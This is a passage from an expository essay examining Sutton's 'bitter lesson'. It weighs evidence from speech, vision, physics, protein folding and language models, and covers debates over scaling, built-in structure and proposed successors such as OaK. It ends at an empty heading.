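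Harpy also contained a lot of human knowledge, because its network encoded a restrictive grammar for a narrow task. According to Erman and colleagues, all of the DARPA systems combined several kinds of knowledge about speech. They mention IBM's work, which relied much less on such constraints, as a separate effort with a different aim. IBM's group helped pioneer hidden Markov models, so the contest Sutton describes took place mostly outside the DARPA programme and after it. Harpy does support the narrower claim that searching one uniform network can beat coordinating many expert modules.

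Sutton is right about the decades that followed. By 1990 hidden Markov models were the best available technique. Their great advantage was that training could estimate their probabilities from recordings, so they improved with more recordings and faster computers. Engineers still supplied the list of speech sounds and a pronunciation dictionary. Around 2010 deep neural networks took over matching audio to speech sounds, at first inside systems that kept the hidden Markov model. Later networks learned to turn audio directly into text, without a dictionary.

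Over this period, systems came to rely less on built-in knowledge and more on data and computation, as Sutton says. But the change was gradual, and for decades the leading systems combined the two.

### Vision

Before 2012, most object recognition systems had a hand-designed stage followed by a learned one. SIFT, a widely used method for the hand-designed stage, finds distinctive points in an image and describes each by the directions in which brightness changes around it. Its designer chose these measurements so the description would change little when an object moved, rotated or appeared at a different size. A classifier, often a support vector machine, then learned which combinations of descriptions indicated a cat or a car.

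AlexNet learned both stages. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network, which had about 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. Its ImageNet error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up in the 2012 contest used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the best entry of the previous two years. This lack of improvement looks like the plateau Sutton describes, although three annual contests are weak evidence.

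The computation was modest, and any well-equipped laboratory could have afforded the two graphics cards. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, but the very large dataset of labelled photographs, the graphics cards fast enough to train on it, and the software that made good use of them were new. The result depended on human labelling as well as faster hardware.

AlexNet's designers also built in some knowledge of images. They used convolution and trained the network on mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after either change. Sutton's statement that "all this is discarded" is accurate for SIFT in object recognition but too broad for vision as a whole, since software that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs kept using SIFT for years.

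Vision nevertheless fits Sutton's account best. Hand-designed features had helped for years, but progress with them had slowed, and then a more general method beat them by a wide margin in a single contest.

### What four successes can show

The four cases show that strong performance doesn't always require hand-built expertise. For chess, AlphaZero alone is enough to show this. Because the same thing happened in quite different fields, it is less likely to be explained by something peculiar to chess or speech.

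These four cases can't show how often general methods win, because Sutton chose them to illustrate the lesson. Suppose general methods eventually win in 90% of fields. Four fields picked at random would then all fit the pattern about 66% of the time. If general methods win in only 50% of fields, all four would fit about 6% of the time, so four fitting fields picked at random would be about ten times as likely under the higher figure. But someone looking for four fitting examples would find them under either figure, so examples chosen that way aren't evidence for one over the other. A fair estimate would need a list of fields drawn up without knowing which methods won in them.

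The cases aren't independent either. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which came from computer vision, and AlphaGo Zero used residual networks from the same field. The success of deep learning around 2012 therefore contributed to at least three of the four cases. All four fields also have clear measures of success and plentiful data. Board games are an extreme case because self-play supplies the data. A field where each example requires a laboratory experiment might turn out differently.

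Whether the lesson seems to hold also depends on when you check. In 2010, hand-built evaluation still dominated chess and hand-designed features still led in vision. Someone who believes the lesson can always say that a field where built-in knowledge is ahead hasn't reached the long run yet. Such a field can count as evidence against Sutton's claim only if the claim comes with a deadline or a prediction of how much compute the general method will need.

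History gives the weakest support to Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, because one method replacing another doesn't establish the cause. Testing the claim requires training the same system with and without the knowledge at several levels of compute, and checking whether the advantage from the knowledge shrinks or reverses as compute increases. Among these four cases, KataGo's ablations come closest to this test, but they cover only about two days of training.

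## The case for built-in structure

Sutton's critics mostly accept that cheaper computation has transformed AI, but they argue that human design still determines which systems work, and that Sutton leaves most of this design out of his account. Several research teams have since tested part of this argument by training similar systems with and without a piece of human knowledge, at increasing amounts of compute.

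### Where the human effort goes

Within about a week of Sutton's essay, Brooks replied with several examples of learning systems that shift human work elsewhere instead of removing it. One was convolutional networks, which people designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He predicted that training would take many orders of magnitude more computation if the network had to learn this too.

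Brooks also thought vision networks lacked other structure they needed. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. People avoid this mistake because they have colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour in different light. Researchers could collect far more labelled photographs instead of building this ability in, but Brooks called that "sleight of hand", because people would have to build and label the collection. He made the same point about choosing a network design and a training procedure, which is also human work.

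Sutton's best answer is that these kinds of work differ in how widely they help. A colour constancy module helps only with colour, while a better architecture or training procedure can help with any task that has enough data. This answer is weaker when people have to supply the data, as they do for language models. Model-generated text can provide more examples of a format, such as a summary, but, as ICLR Blogposts points out, it can't provide new facts.

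Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement learning researcher at Oxford, objected on Twitter in 2019 to Sutton's reading of history. Whiteson argued that researchers discarded the human knowledge that didn't help and kept the knowledge that did, such as the symmetry behind convolution. His "sweet lesson" was that the right prior knowledge is hard to find but makes otherwise intractable problems solvable. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) similarly attributes most advances to new kinds of structure that can use more computation. A plain 1990s-style network could not classify ImageNet photographs, however much computation it had.

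Sutton can accept most of this. The remaining dispute is whether structure that describes a particular task keeps its value as computation grows.

### Data, power and money

Brooks's other objections are about resources. A person may need only a handful of examples to learn what a network learns from billions, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Moore's law was also slowing, and some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip had stretched from one year to twenty. Brooks concluded that researchers should judge a method by everything it requires, including human ingenuity.

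People still learn from far less data than language models do. *Headroom for AI development* puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude, comparing people with a small language model that had trained on 10 trillion tokens and was still generally weaker than GPT-4. Supporters of Sutton's view can answer that whatever structure people are born with came from evolution, a very long search, and not from a designer. That defends search as a method, but it also suggests that a learner with the right structure needs much less data.

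The objection about Moore's law has held up less well. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), by a panel of AI researchers, repeated it and added that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, a rate that could not continue. The panel suggested that the dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end. Five years later, the leading systems are still neural networks, and developers train them with far more compute, which they got by spending more and buying chips designed for the purpose. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, had expected both the higher spending and the specialized chips. He guessed that computing power per dollar might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

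Brooks's argument is stronger for small machines. A battery-powered robot can't use a hundred times more power just so that a general method will work slightly better. Sutton is mainly concerned with which method eventually performs best, but an engineer may care more about which one works well enough and uses little power.

### Scarce data and missing deadlines

Max Welling, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought Sutton had paid too little attention to data. In his 2019 reply, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, he argues that researchers can rely on the data when they have enough of it but must otherwise fill the gaps with human knowledge. A self-driving car, unlike a Go program, has no perfect simulator to generate the rare situations that cause accidents.

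The best reply is that a general model can apply knowledge learned from other data, so a language model trained on a wide range of text may need only a few examples of a new task. That knowledge won't always be enough. AI100 gives the example of heart-lung transplants, of which surgeons have performed only a few hundred worldwide.

Nielsen objects mainly to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately the most effective", because it could mean five years or a hundred and so doesn't help anyone choose a method for the next ten. He guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built like AlphaZero. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that ordinary deep learning is almost hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating subatomic particles on a grid, but works once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo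 Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

Nielsen also thinks Sutton's examples are too narrow. Nobody trained a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms improved the factoring of large numbers more than faster chips did. Sutton's supporters can now partly answer this objection by pointing to language models, a general method that can write conventional software, although the programs themselves still consist of explicit rules.

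### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hardware held deep learning back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the large matrix multiplications badly. Graphics chips, developed for games and films, happened to do them well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

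Hooker thinks the lottery now favours conventional neural networks. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. A new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that customers already used. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers and text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word.

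This hardly counts against Sutton's history, since the methods that won could still use the cheapest available computation. But it changes what the history means, because "general" may partly mean "suited to the chips people happened to build". Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), then attacked scaling more directly in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). There she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, because small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach repeats these examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption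 in AI* (2026).

However, parameter count is a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama did better with about a fifth of the compute, which is impressive but much less so than the 22-fold difference in size suggests. Developers with better methods and data still gain from scaling up, because these improve large models too.

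### Convolution against attention

Image recognition gives a direct test of Brooks's prediction about convolution. *An Image is Worth 16×16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts each photograph into small squares and processes them as if they were words. It drops most of the assumptions in a convolutional network, which Nottingham describes in *the bitter lesson six years on* as the assumptions that neighbouring pixels matter most and that the same features matter everywhere.

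The result depended on the amount of data. Large Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. In a comparison of two models of similar speed, the transformer was well behind with 9 million images and ahead with 90 million. With about 300 million, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best comparable convolutional network, and used about a quarter of the training compute. Brooks had expected learning without built-in convolution to require many orders of magnitude more computation, but the transformer needed more images instead.

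Smith and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave convolutional networks the same advantages, training a series of them on up to 4 billion images with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as Vision Transformers with similar budgets. Convolution helped when images were scarce but made little difference when they were plentiful. That fits Sutton's view that computation matters most in the end, but it contradicts his claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way.

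Vision researchers are having a similar argument about three-dimensional geometry. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports Vincent Sitzmann's prediction that learning will replace even explicit descriptions of where a camera is and which way it points. A reply from Brown University (2026) objects that three-dimensional space is a measurable property of the world, unlike a grammar that linguists devised. That is a good reason to expect a model to need geometry, but the model might still learn geometry from data.

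### Equivariance

Physics offers cleaner tests because some physical symmetries hold exactly. If a force of one unit pushes an atom in a molecule to the right, turning the whole molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise should make the force point up, still with a size of one. A network is equivariant to rotation if turning its input turns its output in the same way. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is the molecule, g is the rotation and f is the network. The molecule's energy is invariant, which means the rotation shouldn't change it.

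Designers can build the rule into the network's arithmetic so that it holds before any training. Or they can use data augmentation, which here means training an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each example so that it learns the rule approximately.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position, using simulated collisions between rigid objects. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the equivariant model did much better on small datasets. Data augmentation closed that gap when the standard model could train on the same examples thousands of times.

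It did not remove the advantage in compute. With practically unlimited data and budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's. Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves, where C is training compute:

Standard: error = 1.03 · C^(−0.268)

Equivariant: error = 0.14 · C^(−0.236)

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the standard model would need about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant one. Taken literally, the curves imply that this compute-equivalent gain falls from 21 at the smallest budget to 9 at the largest, and that the standard model catches up at around 10²⁷ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. But the uncertainty ranges for the two exponents overlap, so the gain may be constant and the curves may never cross.

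A gain of 12 is less useful than it sounds, because these figures count arithmetic operations, and the equivariant model's many small operations ran less efficiently on graphics chips. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant design could therefore lose most of its advantage on chips that suit its rival, which is a small-scale example of Hooker's lottery.

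The standard model also contained human knowledge. Both models moved each object as a rigid whole, because this worked substantially better in early tests than predicting each corner separately. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding one more assumption.

### Molecules and materials

In 2025 two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about predicting the forces between atoms. Chemists can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, but so slowly that a good neural network is a valuable substitute.

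*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compares four kinds of network trained on up to 34 million examples. In all four, atoms pass messages to nearby atoms, but the networks differ in how they represent geometry. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent of each network's scaling law.

| How the network represents geometry | Exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
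|---|---|---|
| Raw relative positions, with no built-in rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 132 times |
| Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.26 | 15 times |
| More detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.40 | 6 times |

If these trends continue, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with compute, the opposite of what Sutton would expect. Training the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent. The four networks also differ in ways besides symmetry, which makes the cause less certain. But the last design's exponent also rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it finer directional features.

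Sutton would have chosen a different unconstrained network for their comparison, though. They left out ordinary transformers, which had been unstable when they tried to scale them up. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, successfully trained one using only the type and coordinates of each atom and overall properties such as charge, without specifying which atoms interact. On some measures of energy and force, their billion-parameter transformer was competitive with an equivariant network that had the same training data and compute.

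The transformer had also learned some of what designers usually build in. In its early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell with roughly the square of the distance, as electrical forces do. The influence dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where designers of other networks usually place a fixed cutoff. In later layers, it reached further when an atom had few close neighbours, which a fixed cutoff doesn't allow.

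The result shows that a general model can learn the physics well enough to compete, but a comparison at one budget can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as the budget increases. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train a stable transformer and the best equivariant network on the same data at many budgets and compare their scaling exponents. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It leaves the transformer unconstrained, but people still supply the symmetry through a training signal that teaches the model's internal representations to change predictably when the molecule rotates.

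### Protein folding

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, seemed in 2021 like an excellent argument for expert design. It kept a separate description of every pair of amino acids. To revise the description of a pair A and C, its "triangular updates" used the descriptions of A with B and B with C, for every third amino acid B. This reflects the geometry of space, where the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Another component built in rotational symmetry.

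AlphaFold 3 dropped that component in 2024. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariance and used data augmentation instead, although they kept the pairs and triangles. *SimpleFold* (2025) dropped those too. It consists of general-purpose transformer blocks, and its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard folding tests. Its training objective still includes one part that comes from the study of proteins, a score for how accurately the model places neighbouring atoms.

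AlphaFold 2's expert design helped produce the data that later made that design unnecessary. SimpleFold's training data included about 9 million structures predicted by earlier folding models, many of them by AlphaFold 2. That is far more than biologists have measured in the laboratory. The sequence looks like a quick version of the bitter lesson because designers removed one piece of expert structure after another, but nobody has shown that a plain transformer could have done as well in 2021.

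### The setup around a model

The same question now arises about the software around a finished model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles in which a system must work out the rules by acting. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in a run verified by ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

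Human design therefore accounts for almost 30 points, which supports Brooks. Whether that design counts as built-in structure depends on what the setup contains. Hints about how the puzzles usually work would count, because they are assumptions about the task, but a better way for the model to keep notes between moves would not, because it would help with any long task. An adaptation to a family of models looks more like the note-keeping example, and Sutton could accept it as a way to help a general method use its computation.

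He would still expect its value to fade. According to *The Bitter Problem*, Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, similarly advises doing without such scaffolding and betting on the next model. If later models reach 100% with the standard setup, the adapted one will have given its users better results in the meantime. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether it still helps after that, because neither score can go any higher.

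### When structure keeps its value

Built-in structure is most likely to give a lasting advantage when it is exactly true. When a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms always rotate with it, so building this rule into a network does no harm, however much data there is. The assumption that nearby pixels matter most is usually true, but a network that relies on it may miss the exceptions. Building in a true assumption can still stop being useful if a general model learns it easily, as the molecular transformer partly did.

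The advantage also depends on how fast the hardware runs the structured operations. If structure cuts arithmetic by a factor of 12 but makes each operation ten times slower, the net speedup is only a factor of 1.2. Better software could recover much of the lost speed, but developers will write it only if enough of them want to use the method.

Methods that rely on data and compute tend to overtake methods with built-in structure when examples are plentiful or easy to generate, as with photographs, rotated molecules and predicted proteins. Methods with built-in structure may stay ahead for much longer when each example requires an operation or a laboratory experiment.

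## Whether language models are enough or a new paradigm is needed

Language models are hard to judge by the bitter lesson because they use far more computation than earlier methods but also absorb far more human knowledge. Some researchers cite the lesson as a reason to keep scaling them, while Sutton cites it as a reason to expect that something else will replace them.

### The scaling hypothesis

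In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Its design was two years old and it was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took this as evidence for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, which holds that computation matters a great deal but people must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

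Branwen starts his explanation of why text prediction could lead to intelligence with the loss, which he measures in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character code seems equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| About 2 | Which words go together, so that some sentences make sense |
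| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader who guesses the next character |

The later improvements reduce a model's loss only slightly but greatly affect whether its text makes sense. Suppose a model can't tell whether "he" or "she" should refer to Janelle in a sentence of 73 characters. Guessing at random adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character, but any reader would notice a wrong guess. Branwen argues that the last few tenths of a bit come from the hard cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. A model that predicted these as well as people do would have to understand them.

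He also explains why a network would learn rules instead of memorising. A small model with little data will store the few sums it sees, because that is easier than learning to add. The internet contains far too many sums to store, so with enough data, learning to add becomes easier.

Branwen admitted that he had never found this argument convincing before GPT-3. A perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but training might never get close to one, because it might require more text than exists or the model might use its capacity on more and more trivia. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

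Branwen thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in the natural-logarithm units that scaling laws use. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only about a quarter. GPT-3's new abilities are more striking because a smaller improvement in prediction produced them, but this also makes the loss a poorer guide to what a model will be able to do. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

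### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei had set out a similar view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with Patel, published as *Dario Amodei*. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little and a few ingredients matter a lot. He recalled seven of them:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
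3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. a training objective that can keep scaling
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network.

Amodei said this was basically the same as Sutton's lesson. One important difference is that two of the seven ingredients concern data, which for language models is mostly text that people wrote, while Sutton's essay contains little about data.

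The fifth ingredient in Amodei's hypothesis is an objective that scales. Predicting text is one and earning rewards through reinforcement learning is another, so he sees reasoning models as more evidence for the hypothesis. He reported that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning, as developers had already published for mathematics contests. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise as pretraining did. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could continue a list of house sizes and prices with plausible values. On this view, training on contest mathematics is narrow in the way GPT-1's training was, and training on thousands of varied tasks will generalise more widely, as GPT-2's did.

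A year earlier, Amodei had called reasoning models a new paradigm, but here he treats them as the same hypothesis with a second objective. If any successful training signal can count as "an objective that scales", hardly any success could refute the hypothesis. It would still be wrong if, for example, progress depended on separate hand-designed modules for memory, planning and physics, or if reinforcement learning never generalised beyond the tasks it covers.

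Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

### Sutton's case against language models

A language model is trained on situations and what a person said in them, so it learns to predict what people say. Sutton's first objection to language models, in his September 2025 interview with Patel, was that predicting what people say is different from having a model of the world, which would predict what will happen.

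The distinction is less sharp than he suggests. Text includes records of what happened, such as laboratory results, weather reports and error messages from failed code. A model can't predict these well just from patterns in how people talk. But people chose which experiments to run and which results to record, and the model had no chance to try a different experiment.

He also objects that language models have no goal. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied that it couldn't be, because the prediction doesn't influence the tokens that arrive. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is better than another. This undermines the usual defence of pretraining, that imitation gives a model good starting beliefs for later learning. Starting beliefs have to be about something that experience can confirm or correct, and Sutton thinks imitation doesn't supply that.

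This is a fair description of a base model, but not of a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, which is rewarded only for correct answers. Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that they could have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics was a special case, closer to calculation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

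Sutton's strongest objection is that deployed models stop learning. A model may adjust to a user's surprising reply for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the same point. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. Sutton doubts that any training set could contain all of that in advance, because the world is so much larger than any agent, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis.

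Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He argues that language models can improve only up to the limits of human data, while systems that learn from experience can generate as much data as they have time for. But in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he presented language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample, and said we would "just have to see" whether something supersedes them. In a podcast that year, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence and called training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

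### An era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) considers what should replace imitation and describes three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero taught themselves inside games with exact rules. In the era of human data, language models gained much broader abilities but lost the capacity to discover things for themselves. The coming era of experience is supposed to combine those broader abilities with the capacity for discovery.

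Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to differ from chatbots in four ways. Their experience would be one continuous stream lasting months or years. They would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through conversation. Their rewards would come from measured results, so a health assistant would learn from the user's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. And they could reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. In support of this last point, Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, and could have corrected that error only by testing its beliefs against the world.

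Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs based on human work and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. That is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but weaker evidence for Sutton's claim that imitation is the wrong place to start, because AlphaProof started by imitating human work.

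Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the transition may already have begun inside language models, and they mention reinforcement learning at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", which is hard to reconcile with the faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026.

Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to test the stricter idea. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the laboratory will use no pretraining or imitation.

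### How OaK is supposed to work

Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". He wants the design to contain nothing specific to our world, not even three-dimensional space, and to leave the agent to discover such things while it runs. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps that the agent repeats throughout its lifetime. Sutton likes to illustrate them with a baby playing with toys. A similar example is a robot that has just knocked over a rattle.

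1. **Feature.** The agent constructs a new feature, a signal that is high in some situations and low in others. Here it is high when the rattle is making a noise.
2. **Subproblem.** The agent sets itself the task of bringing that feature about.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns a way of behaving that solves the subproblem, together with a rule for when to stop. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an option. The robot's option is to reach, grip and shake until it hears the noise.
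4. **Transition model.** The agent learns what running the option leads to: what situation it will probably end up in and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. **Planning.** The agent uses these models to compare sequences of options and improves its behaviour accordingly.

The robot can then use its new abilities to form new features. If shaking the rattle brings a parent into the room, "parent present" can become a feature, which gives the robot a new subproblem to work on.

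Planning with options takes much less computation than planning with single movements. If shaking the rattle takes 40 movements with five choices for each, there are 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, possible sequences. A robot with ten learned options that looks three options ahead has only 1,000 plans to compare. This is also why Sutton dislikes world models that simulate physics in detail. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, he said a model should predict things such as whether taking a job would make you happy, as Hu Hanyan (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet The Paper.

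OaK still relies on human design, since people chose its five steps. Sutton can argue that these steps are the "meta-methods" his 2019 essay allowed, because they describe how to learn and contain no facts about rattles or jobs.

All of OaK's parts must keep learning at once, and neural networks do this badly. Training on new material can overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units. OaK adds a separate learning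 rate for every weight, which the agent adjusts from experience, according to MIT CSAIL's announcement of the May lecture. Weights that hold reliable knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast.

Sutton told the MIT audience that he couldn't show OaK working at a large scale, mainly because reliable continual learning didn't exist yet. This matters for an argument based on the bitter lesson, which favours methods that demonstrably improve as computation grows. OaK has no scaling curves, while those for language models cover many orders of magnitude.

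In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton considers present deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The Decoder reports that Oak Lab eventually hopes to run a trillion-parameter agent on only 20 watts, with both learning and planning happening in real time. Brooks cited the brain's 20 watts against Sutton's argument in 2019, so the two now share this aim.

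By a rough calculation, current hardware is far from the goal. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train language models, holds 80 gigabytes and draws up to 700 watts. Storing the parameters would take 25 of these chips, which together can draw 17,500 watts, almost 900 times the target. Learning would need extra memory on top of that, though using only some of the parameters at each step would help. Sutton told Jin Yezi (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that much of the waste comes from moving data between memory and processor, and that he wants hardware that leaves the data where it is. If OaK needs new chips to work well, it faces the problem Hooker described, that manufacturers build for the methods customers already use.

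### Sutskever and LeCun on what is missing

Other prominent researchers also think something is missing, but they disagree with Sutton about what it is.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research, this time with very big computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

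Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career. His argument is about learning efficiency, and he does not object to learning from human data as such. The argument is also consistent with the scaling laws, which predict how much the loss will fall as data is added, but not whether some other method could do as well with a thousandth of the data.

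Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing part is a world model learned from video and other sensory data. He proposes training a network to predict how an abstract summary of a scene will change after an action. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. A summary can omit those details and still include an approaching car. The system then plans by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. According to The Tech, LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that pursues alternatives to language models.

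LeCun supports this by comparing how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two megabytes a second, has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much as all the text a large language model trains on. The comparison shows that vision is a rich source of data, but not that intelligence depends on it, since people born blind reason well.

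His argument that language models are bound to go wrong as they write has held up less well. If every token has an independent chance e of being a fatal mistake, a text of n tokens contains no such mistake with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models routinely write that much before they answer, and they get more accurate as they write more. The formula fails because it assumes that mistakes are permanent, while these models can notice an error and correct it.

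LeCun and Sutton would build quite different systems. LeCun has long compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict is the sponge and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. Sutton thinks reward gives the rest of intelligence its purpose. So the view that language models aren't enough has many supporters, far more than any particular successor has.

### Replies to Sutton

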